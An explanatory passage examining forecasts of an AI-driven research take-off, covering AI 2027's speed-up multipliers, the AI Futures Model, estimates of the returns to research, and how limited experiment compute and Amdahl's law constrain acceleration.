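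To get from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth, AI 2027 assumes a power law, in which every tenfold cut in compute reduces speed to 40% of its previous value. A thirtyfold cut is 1.48 tenfold cuts (the base-10 logarithm of 30), so the researchers' speed falls to 0.4^1.48, or about 26% of what it would be with full compute. The researchers work 30 times faster at 26% efficiency, so the company makes progress 7.8 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland made a small arithmetical slip and gave the result of this formula as 22%, which leads to 6.6, and they rounded this to 7.

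Three more adjustments get from this company to one staffed by superhuman AI researchers:

- Having 30 times as many workers makes progress 3 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland got this figure by brainstorming what the extra workers could do.
- Making every worker as good as the best makes it 2.5 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if all their colleagues were as good as the best instead of the median. Eight replied, with a median of 6.25. A real company already has some of its best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root.
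- Replacing a varied staff with copies of one system multiplies progress by 0.25 to 0.95, or about a half. They describe this as a wild guess.

Multiply 7, 3, 2.5 and a half, and you get about 26. The 90% interval is 8 to 139.

The answer depends heavily on how you interpret the responses of the six people in the Slack poll. The next table holds the three adjustments fixed and varies only how much of their speed researchers keep after a tenfold cut in compute.

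| Speed kept with a tenth of the compute | Speed-up from working 30 times faster | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (lowest answer) | 2.8 | 10 |
| 40% (Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure) | 7.8 | 28 |
| 60% (median answer) | 14 | 52 |
| 100% (highest answer) | 30 | 110 |

The answer of 100% came from someone describing theoretical work, so it probably has little bearing on an AI company. The adjustment from 60% to 40% is in a sensible direction, but the poll gives no basis for its size, and the adjustment roughly halves the final multiplier.

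Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagreed with each other about this step. AI systems don't sleep, so compared with a human's working week they may be more like 60 or 100 times faster. Lifland wanted to raise the 7 to about 10 to allow for this. Kokotajlo kept it at 7, partly because he didn't want to extrapolate that far from a question about a tenfold cut in compute.

#### 24, from five interviews

The estimate of 24 uses interviews that Forethought published as *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*. In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. In this scenario, the company's compute kept growing at its usual rate, and the company had enough extra compute to run the copies.

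In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the researchers first picked one of their own projects that had taken at least a month and discussed how much faster it would have gone. Then they estimated how long the copies would take to make three, ten and thirty years' worth of normal progress. Their answers suggested that overall AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, though they stressed how unsure they were.

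Most of them expected experiments to be the main constraint. One already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. They disagreed about how much better planning would help. One thought people are already good at choosing experiments, and that noisy results limit how good anyone can get. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so AIs that could pick those out might gain a great deal. Small experiments would speed up most, since most of the time they take is spent writing code, but some techniques fail on small models and work on large ones. Training on human feedback, for instance, may do nothing for GPT-2 but still work for GPT-3.

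Kokotajlo and Lifland took the geometric mean of the answers, which gives less weight to very high ones, and got about 5. They doubled it because the question covered all AI progress, and about half of that comes from compute, which the copies don't speed up. They then multiplied by 2.5 because superhuman researchers are all as good as the best human. The result was 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

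Doubling 5 gives a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress from 900 times the labour, and ten is roughly the cube root of 900. Aschenbrenner's decade of progress in a year needs only the sixth root of his million-fold increase in labour, so the five researchers were more optimistic than he was about what each extra unit of labour achieves. But the returns may well be worse at a million times the labour than at 900 times.

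Forethought recruited the five through its authors' professional contacts and warned that the group best represents researchers who expect fairly fast progress over the next decade. It also warned that real AI systems won't have the same mix of skills as the staff they replace.

#### How much the agreement is worth

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two survey-based estimates came out so close together. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates include a factor of 2.5 taken from the same eight friends. Without that factor, both would be about 10.

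The estimates of 26 and 24 also differ in how they account for the loss of variety. The 26 includes a penalty of about a half because the AI workers are copies of one system. In Forethought's scenario, each employee has their own copies, so the company keeps its variety. Kokotajlo and Lifland then replace everyone with the best researcher but don't apply the penalty, which would reduce the 24 to about 12.

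The simulation treats all of these multipliers as fixed, so its ranges for the calendar times reflect only uncertainty about how long humans would take. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this as a limitation that they had no time to fix. Their own interval for the superhuman researcher multiplier of 26 runs from 8 to 139. If the next multiplier stays ten times higher, the formula for calendar time gives 11 months for the 19-year gap at the low end of that interval and about 20 days at the high end.

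They also asked professional forecasters at a company called FutureSearch about the 19-year gap, and three answered. Their combined forecast was that humans alone would need 11.5 years, less than Kokotajlo and Lifland thought, but that the AI-driven company would need one year instead of 0.3. The average speed-up would be about 12, compared with 64 in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. The two groups agree that this step could take a year or less, but they disagree widely about how much of the speed comes from AI.

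### Beyond the best human researcher

Nobody has worked with a researcher better than the best human, so for the later milestones Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated from differences between people. They had asked the same eight friends how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best at choosing experiments, leaving engineering skill aside. The median answer was 3.25 times. A superintelligent researcher is two such jumps above the best human, so it should be about 3.25 × 3.25, or roughly ten, times better than a merely superhuman one. That raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. If the median answer had been 2, the multiplier would have risen to 100.

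AI 2027 estimated that the step to superintelligence was 1.25 times as large as the previous step, which would multiply the 250 by about 18. It reduced this factor to 8 to allow for diminishing returns, giving a multiplier of 2,000.

The argument for extrapolating is that human ability shows no sign of levelling off at the top. The best researchers seem to be far ahead of the merely good, and it would be a coincidence if the best person alive were close to the limit of what is possible. Kokotajlo and Lifland speculate that if there were a thousand or a million Earths, somebody on one of them would be about ten times better at choosing experiments than anyone on ours. They think that AI systems at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better. In *AI 2027* the multiplier reaches a million by 2035, but they say they put little effort into that figure and that the story would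 be much the same if the multiplier stopped at 1,000.

#### How 19 years becomes 60

The human-only times for these gaps come from a formula for diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI researchers get better by a constant factor each time the total amount of research doubles. Each doubling requires as much research as was done before it, so it takes humans twice as long as the previous one.

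They measure research in years of work at the 2025 rate. By the time an AI matches the company's median researcher, they assume, people have done 10 years' worth. They guess that humans would then need another 5 years to reach a superhuman researcher, making 15. The total has grown by a factor of 1.5. A superintelligent researcher is twice as far away again, so the total must grow by 1.5 two more times:

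15 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75

Subtract the 15 years already done, and humans need about 19 more.

Suppose that the step from a median researcher to a superhuman one takes 10 years instead of 5. The total doubles from 10 to 20, and then has to double twice more, to 80, so humans would need another 60 years. Doubling one guess more than triples the result, and with the multipliers unchanged, the calendar time rises from under four months to about 11 months.

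Kokotajlo and Lifland give this input an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. The formula gives a gap of 2.3 years when the input is 1 year and 394 years when it is 25, which is why the interval around their 19-year estimate runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

AI 2027 uses the same formula for the last gap, but also guesses that getting to superintelligence takes 1.5 jumps of the size just described, with an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5. Each jump multiplies the total by 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5), so 1.5 jumps raise it from 33.75 to about 114, and humans would need about 80 more years. In the simulation, where the inputs vary together, the median is 95 years.

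If the gap is 7.5 jumps wide and everything else stays the same, humans need almost 15,000 years. High values for both guesses give far more, which is why the top of the interval reaches a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this is probably too high, though they can imagine progress slowing that much if nobody adds any compute. The "century" of human research in the last two months of the take-off is the middle of this range. It is an estimate of how far away superintelligence is, made by guessing the number of jumps and raising another guess to that power.

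### The model that replaced it

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They think this is unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

In the same month, AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model to replace it. The new model simulates the growth of compute, coding ability and "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), instead of relying on guesses about how many years humans would need between milestones. Its take-off starts from an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. This milestone is easier to reach than a superhuman coder, which has to match what that staff could do with 30 copies of each person, all working 30 times faster.

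Lifland told AXRP that the human-only years were the biggest weakness of the old method, because it is hard even to know how to ask people about them. He was more comfortable with the multipliers, because he and Kokotajlo at least had surveys about those.

He expects most of the speed in a fast take-off to come from research taste. Unlimited coding labour might give a company a 15-fold speed-up, he said, but after that it would be waiting for experiments. Doubling its research taste would make every experiment twice as valuable. Progress accelerates, even on a fixed stock of chips, if each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves research taste enough to supply the additional research needed for the next tenfold gain.

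To estimate how fast taste improves, AI Futures Project still uses surveys about the gap between median and top researchers, but it now combines them with historical data on how quickly AI systems have passed through the human range in other fields. To estimate how much research is needed, the model uses the record of AI progress since the 2010s.

The results are less dramatic than before. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. At his median settings, better research taste is not enough by itself to make progress accelerate, and it is enough in only 38% of his simulations. He then raised the one-year and three-year probabilities to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI systems that design and build better hardware. Kokotajlo, whose settings are more aggressive,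 considers the model the best of its kind but trusts it less on how fast take-off will be than on when it will begin.

In the interview, Lifland gave a median of two years for the same stretch, with about a 20% chance that it takes more than ten. The old forecast's median was about one year, measured from a more advanced starting point.

#### Corrections and updates

Lifland also described a mistake in a companion forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive. The mistake was to assume that if AI makes researchers twice as fast, software will improve twice as fast for as long as that lasts. But researchers who go twice as fast also use up the easy discoveries twice as fast, so the gain shrinks. The take-off forecast avoids this mistake because it compares humans and AI crossing the same gap, with the same discoveries left to find.

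The new model is also sensitive to its inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one setting can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The setting controls whether AI systems' "time horizon", the length of the tasks they can complete, doubles faster and faster. It mostly affects when take-off starts, but Lifland expects an early start and a fast take-off to go together. If automating coding takes little extra compute and few new algorithms, the steps after it probably will too.

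AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts twice since then. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, it added two ways of predicting the date that don't use time horizons. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses how much AI speeds up their programmers. Both gave dates similar to those from the time-horizon method. The August update also estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The research speed-up was further behind schedule than the other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

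The August version also accounts for the time it takes to train new models. The earlier version had left this out, which made very fast take-offs look too likely. A company that finds a better algorithm usually has to train a model with it before it gets a better AI researcher. In *AI 2027*, the AI systems mostly improve without being retrained from scratch. Simulating the training runs makes take-off somewhat slower. Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland as a forecaster for this update, suspected there were other delays nobody had thought of. He gave a 25% chance that they would prevent AI from getting from automated coding to beating top experts at nearly every cognitive task in less than six months.

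Lifland told AXRP that the most important unknown was how quickly research taste improves as AI systems become more capable, and that essentially nobody had studied this publicly. By August, P-Zero Research had started measuring it, and its unpublished results persuaded Lifland to assume faster improvement. He also raised his estimate of how many times better the top researchers are than the median, from 3.7 to 4.

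## How do diminishing returns change the ratio?

Any forecast of take-off needs a rule for turning research effort into progress. Solomonoff's rule was one for one, while Aschenbrenner needed progress to grow only with the sixth root of effort. Economists have a standard formula that covers both, and most recent work on take-off uses some version of it:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−b) · E^k

*A* is software efficiency, *E* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The left-hand side is how fast *A* is rising. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to think about:

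growth rate of A = c · E^k ÷ A^b

The exponent *k* measures how well researchers work in parallel. If *k* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If *k* is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because people duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others.

The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 29%, unless research effort grows enough to make up for it. Some gains can only be made once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which AI companies can't do again.

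Dividing *k* by *b* gives *r*, the returns to research. When effort grows steadily, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. It also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, which is how researchers usually estimate it.

### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

In 1998, Hanson asked why computers hadn't improved faster as more engineers worked on them. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, gives the best-known answer. They found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The extra engineers helped, but the problems got harder at about the same rate. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in other fields, including agriculture and drug development.

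An intelligence explosion is still possible when ideas get much harder to find. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over about four decades, or roughly 7% a year, while chip density doubled every two years, or about 35% a year. Dividing 35 by 7 gives an *r* of about 5 for chips, so the returns to research were high despite this difficulty. Chip progress didn't explode, because people did the research and a better chip doesn't produce more engineers.

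Bloom and colleagues measured effort by research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Adding people without adding equipment would have achieved less. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make this point when they apply the formula to AI. Their paper has more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

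### What a human century costs

If two companies start with the same software but one has more researchers, both face the same discoveries in the same order of difficulty, so *b* doesn't affect how much sooner the larger one reaches a given point. Tadepalli solves the equation and finds that the increase in *A*^*b* is proportional to the running total of *E*^*k*. You can therefore measure progress in constant-effort years, or years of work by a staff that stays at its present size. The examples that follow are calculated from the formula and aren't anyone's forecast.

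Suppose *k* = 0.5 and a company has 100 times the research effort. The square root of 100 is 10, so the company makes 10 constant-effort years of progress each calendar year, rather than 100. To make 100 such years of progress in one calendar year, it would need 100², or 10,000, times the effort.

If the human staff would have grown by 4% a year instead of staying constant, and *k* is still 0.5, the century's progress equals (e² − 1) ÷ 0.02, or about 319 years of work at the starting staff size. Fitting that into one year takes 319², or about 100,000, times the starting effort.

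The answer is very sensitive to *k*:

| k | Effort needed for a century in a year, if the human staff stays fixed | If the human staff grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1,000,000 times | 9,000,000 times |
| 0.5 | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 1,300 times |
| 1.4 | 27 times | 430 times |

Kokotajlo and Lifland used interviews with five researchers, whose answers implied something close to the top row but also allowed for a shortage of compute.

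AI companies might have enough chips to reach some of these numbers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do one human researcher's daily work. That would make 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. For a company with 2,000 human researchers, this is a 10,000-fold increase, with a range of 1,000 to 100,000. At *k* = 0.5, the middle of that range is just enough for a century of work by a fixed staff, and the top is about enough for a century by a growing one. But the company would have to devote all the chips it uses to run models to research, and its experiments would have to keep up with the added researchers.

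#### How large a century is

The formula also gives the size of the improvement, which is a problem for the claim. If software efficiency triples every year for a century, it improves by a factor of 3^100, or about 10^48. That is far above Davidson's ceiling of 10^12 and the ceiling of 10^4 in GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy. At that rate, software would reach GATE's ceiling after about 8 years and Davidson's after about 25.

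But a fixed human staff wouldn't keep up today's pace. If *b* is 1 and efficiency is tripling each year at the start, a staff that never grows would improve it about 110-fold in a hundred years. The current trend would produce the same improvement in a little over four years. With an *r* of 1, efficiency would keep tripling every year only if the staff did too, and the staff would end the century 10^48 times its original size.

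So "a century of human progress" can mean a gain of about 100 or a gain of 10^48. Both ceilings are above the first figure and below the second.

### When the software supplies the researchers

In a software intelligence explosion, research effort depends on *A*. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. *E* is then proportional to *A*, and the formula becomes

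growth rate of A = c · A^(k−b)

Each doubling of *A* doubles the workforce, which speeds up progress by a factor of 2^*k*. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, which slows progress by a factor of 2^*b*. If *k* is larger than *b*, so that *r* is above 1, the next doubling takes less time than the last. If *r* is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate, and if *r* is below 1, growth slows.

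Chan and colleagues work through an example with *k* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01, the averages of estimates from three areas of AI. Each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, based on recent software progress. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

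How many years of human research do those 17 months contain? Software efficiency has improved 512-fold, and the same formula shows how long humans would have needed to do that (this is again arithmetic):

| What humans would have done instead | Years they would need |
|---|---|
| Kept up today's pace of a doubling every 4.5 months | 3.4 |
| Expanded their staff 2.3-fold every year, as OpenAI has since late 2022 | 5 |
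| Expanded their staff by 4% a year | 53 |
| Kept their staff fixed | 330 |

The speed-up ratio for the same 17 months is about 2.3 in the top row and about 230 in the bottom row. Two people may therefore expect the same events even if one forecasts a few years of progress in 17 months and the other forecasts a few centuries.

The example also depends on *k*. A *k* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill, who made the underlying estimates for Epoch AI in 2025, call values of *k* above 1 unrealistic. They hope *r* is still roughly right, because their data constrain the ratio of *k* to *b* better than either number alone. Even with the same *r*, lowering *k* to 0.5 means a tenfold acceleration takes about 44 months instead of 17.

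If the example continues, it reaches infinity about 19 months after the start, much as Solomonoff's model did. Chan and colleagues accept that this can't happen, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They also point out that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Ho and Whitfill make the same objection with an imaginary company that employs infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, the researcher behind OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the formula, this company would make infinite progress at once, but in practice its researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

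#### Fast progress with an r below 1

The value *r* = 1 separates progress that is speeding up from progress that is slowing down. People sometimes also use it to separate a fast take-off from a slow one, which is a mistake because progress may already be very fast when it starts to slow.

Suppose *k* is 0.5, *r* is 0.8, and research effort jumps 1,000-fold when AI takes over. Progress immediately becomes 32 times as fast. Each doubling then takes 9% longer than the last, but after 13 doublings the pace is still ten times today's. If each doubling took 4.5 months before the jump, those 13 would have taken about five years at the old pace, but the larger workforce completes them in a little over three months.

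Eth and Davidson's argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) begins with this kind of jump. They expect that once AI can do all AI research, companies will soon be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. Whether progress then accelerates further is a separate question. The example with 13 doublings leaves out the time needed for training runs, which can take three months each. Eth and Davidson think companies could get around this obstacle, partly because more efficient algorithms also make training runs shorter.

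### How fast algorithms improve

To estimate *r*, you need to know how fast software efficiency has been growing. Eth and Davidson collected figures that vary widely between areas of AI. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For translation systems, the compute needed halved every 4 to 6 months. For systems that play the video game Dota, it halved every 25 days, though that figure covers a short period and comes from a rougher analysis.

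For language models, the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen faster, halving about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but some of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose their six-month doubling time because it is about midway between the two figures.

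Their estimate for growth in research effort is lower than this, so they conclude that AI progress would probably accelerate after full automation. Tadepalli reports their range for *r* as 1 to 4, alongside later and earlier estimates. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, gives one of these. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) give another from their study of computer chess, where decades of game results provide an unusually good record of progress.

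| Estimate | Area of AI | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1 to 4 |

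Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. The six estimates also share data and methods, so they are not independent evidence for an explosion.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. They measured research effort by counting published papers, but only those in the area they were studying. For language models, this leaves out computer vision, which produced some important techniques they use. They had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they had to assume steady progress. Economists developed the formula for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

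### Progress that came from bigger computers

A more serious problem is that AI companies were buying far more compute during the years these estimates cover. If some of the progress came from the extra compute, crediting all of it to researchers makes the estimates of *r* too high.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, and its result depends heavily on whether compute counts as research effort. They estimated that OpenAI's staff grew at 0.85 a year, its compute at 1.3, and training efficiency at 1.1 (these are natural-log rates, so 1.1 means tripling each year). If only staff counts as research effort, *r* is 1.1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.3. If compute makes up two-thirds of the effort, as they guess from company spending, effort grows at 1.15 a year and *r* drops to just under 1. They think the true value could be higher, because academic research also contributes and has been growing more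 slowly.

Even this treats compute only as something researchers use for experiments, when extra compute may also be what makes a better algorithm worth having. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli reports that a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, and only about 2.6 from improvements that help equally at any scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, for example, gives large gains with a lot of compute but small ones with a little.

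The scale-independent gains amounted to about 9% a year, while staff grew 86% a year. If those were the only gains available on fixed hardware, *r* would be about 0.1, and AI-driven progress would fade quickly. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a company that automates its research would already have enormous compute, and its AI researchers could still look for algorithms that work well at that scale. But they couldn't count on the next scale-up to make those algorithms more valuable.

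Chan and colleagues agree that growth in compute biases past estimates upwards, but they list reasons why *r* could be higher. Most estimates ignore improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools for the model to use. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single improvements of this kind often raised performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, at least in particular areas.

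Researchers who disagree about *r* therefore mostly disagree about what they should count, and more precise statistics wouldn't settle it.

### More researchers or better ones

In the formula, a company can always make up for worse researchers by hiring more of them. Tadepalli points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. The formula also implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. Ho and Whitfill have a similar worry and doubt that infinite copies of GPT-2 would have much effect on the world.

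Most estimates of *r* use training efficiency, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently the models run. More efficient training lets a company build a smarter model, but nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in intelligence is worth. Ho and Whitfill think accounting for intelligence could raise or lower *r*. Smarter researchers might be worth far more than extra ones, which would raise it. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, so measuring progress by intelligence would lower it.

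Tadepalli deals with this by replacing the single *r* with two, one for capability and one for efficiency. In his model, AI can do some of the many tasks that make up AI research. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets out of each chip on the tasks it can do.

An explosion needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the company ends up with almost unlimited AI labour for some tasks but has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can help with more tasks, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour across them.

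Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth of 0.92 a year, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. The other half is split equally among three estimates based on training, including the very low one for gains that don't depend on scale. Research staff grew at 0.86 a year, so the returns are 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. If you drop the very low estimate and keep the other weights in proportion, the returns rise to about 1.26.

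Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list showing which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons and estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks. He finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After crediting a little under half of the growth in horizons to software, he gets capability returns of 3.45. This is well above 1, but his figure for long tasks comes from only 15 tasks of more than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours.

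Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

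Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, a constraint that could make an explosion harder. It also assumes AI never takes over research completely. It counts better-than-human research taste only as a gain in efficiency, so it doesn't test Lifland's main argument for a fast take-off.

### Three years in one, or ten

Knowing that *r* is above 1 isn't enough to estimate how much progress an explosion would bring before it ended. Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate this by combining *r* with estimates of how much faster research would go when AI first took it over and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They gave about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress ten years into one. The 60% figure is slightly above the even odds Davidson has given elsewhere.

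Davidson equates ten of these years with about ten orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, because they include the usual growth in compute. He says this is more than many technologies have ever achieved and about as much as computer hardware has achieved in its history. By the same conversion, a century of progress would multiply efficiency by 10^100.

He also thinks *r* could plausibly be below 1 already, in which case the explosion would soon fade. Even if it starts above 1, he sees a good chance it would fall below 1 somewhere in those ten orders of magnitude.

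The forecast led to an argument on the forum LessWrong. A critic thought the paper had far too much mathematical detail for its evidence, and that readers would think its authors knew much more than they did. In particular, the critic saw no real evidence about the limits of software, which largely determine how big the explosion gets.

Davidson accepted part of this criticism. He had estimated the limits by asking people with relevant expertise how much various improvements might achieve. One estimate, a factor of 3 to 30, covered all the improvements nobody had specifically thought of, and he agreed that it was "especially ungrounded". He added warnings about guesswork to the paper.

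But he didn't accept that a simpler paper would have made better predictions. With an explicit model, readers can change an assumption they dislike and see how the result changes, and several had already done so. He also argued that evidence supports some of the inputs, including *r* and the gap between present algorithms and the human brain. In his view, the paper contains at least as much evidence as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or the take-off forecast in *AI 2027*.

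Davidson is right that his critics would also have to guess, and it helps to have the guesses written down. But larger forecasts have less evidence behind them. A forecast of three years of progress in one year depends mostly on the initial speed-up and on *r*, and researchers have at least some data on both. A forecast of anything close to a century depends on the limits of software, where Davidson's evidence is weakest and his own ceiling is far too low to allow that much progress.

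### Is the loop too weak?

The futurist Ramez Naam wrote in a September 2026 guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog that, on the best current data, AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI systems to do research without human help eventually, and progress to be very fast by the standards of other technologies, but he doubts that this will become a runaway explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough. Part of his case is that AI systems do much worse on real research tasks inside OpenAI than their benchmark scores would suggest.

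A loop that only just sustains itself has an *r* of 1. If Naam's "strength" is on the same scale, his estimate is 0.1 to 0.2, below the bottom of every range in the table of estimates. The scale-independent gains from Gundlach and colleagues would give an *r* that low, but they are the most pessimistic evidence available, and using them alone means ignoring the falling cost of running AI models.

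Naam's claim is easier to defend as a description of the loop today, when people still do much of the research. The estimates of *r* describe what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. A weak loop can become strong as AI systems learn to do more of the work.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, examines this intermediate stage and when AI systems can keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute. Chan and colleagues draw on this analysis to argue that the productivity gains from AI haven't reached that threshold yet, but that the gains from newer systems are probably getting close. They agree with Naam that the loop isn't self-sustaining now, but disagree about how far it has to go. "Probably getting close" is hard to square with a factor of 5 to 10.

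Naam admits he could be wrong, because forecasters have often underestimated AI. Smith, introducing the post, called himself agnostic. He wasn't sure the dispute mattered much in practice, since he expects AI to be far beyond human ability by 2040 with or without an explosion.

Better data could narrow the gap. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making AI companies report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments, because they think researchers can learn little more from the existing data. One of their proposals is to randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and measure how much less those with small budgets discover.

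## How far does limited compute hold the ratio down?

Most estimates of *r* treat research effort as one quantity. But AI research needs compute for experiments as well as labour, and in a software intelligence explosion only the labour grows. If a company has a million AI researchers but the same chips as before, most of the researchers may be waiting for experiments to finish.

Researchers have to wait for experiments because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will improve an AI model. Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, explains in *When Decades Become Days* that researchers have plenty of ideas but must test them to find the good ones. In a typical experiment, they change something about the training process, train a new model from scratch, and check whether it is better.

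Suppose a researcher spends two days writing code and three days waiting for the experiment to run. If AI makes the coding 100 times faster, the cycle shrinks from five days to just over three, so the researcher completes experiments only 1.7 times as fast.

The researcher could start other experiments in the meantime, but only on spare chips, which may be scarce. Kokotajlo and Lifland picture a typical month in which most of an AI company's compute goes to one big training run. Research teams share the rest, and each team trains one small model a week, with even smaller runs in between to debug its code. While one team writes code or studies its results, the chips run another team's experiments. If the chips are already busy, a hundred times as many researchers can't run a hundred times as many experiments of the same size, so they have to run smaller experiments or choose better ones.

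### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which bears the name of the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest stays at its old speed, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose AI does 90% of the work of AI research 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.9% of the original time and the other 10% takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 10.9% of the original time, which makes research about 9 times faster. Even if the AI did its 90% instantly, research would be only 10 times faster.

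For a speed-up ratio of 100, less than 1% of the work can stay at its old speed, which is less than 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. For a ratio of 2,000, AI 2027's multiplier for artificial superintelligence, the limit is just over a minute.

Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, doubts that AI companies can get the remainder that low. Besides designing, running and analysing experiments, their staff collect and clean data, write tests, manage training runs and check that models are safe. Teaching a model law or business planning may also take separate data and experts. In the discussion below the essay, Newman imagines AI research as 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI becomes better than people at 190 of them but is little help with the other ten, those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can't go more than 100 times faster. He adds that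 people often run into Amdahl's law when they try to make a system just twice as fast, and he calls a forecast of a 2,000-fold speed-up "pricing to perfection".

Some of the slow work may happen outside the company. *When Decades Become Days* gives the example of Waymo, which has spent years testing self-driving cars on real roads. Waymo rented a San Francisco car park next to two apartment buildings, and the idle cars began honking at each other at night. Nobody on the development team seems to have expected this, and the problem appeared only once the cars were in use on a large scale. The pace of research in *AI 2027* leaves no time to learn from such surprises.

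### Better experiments instead of faster ones

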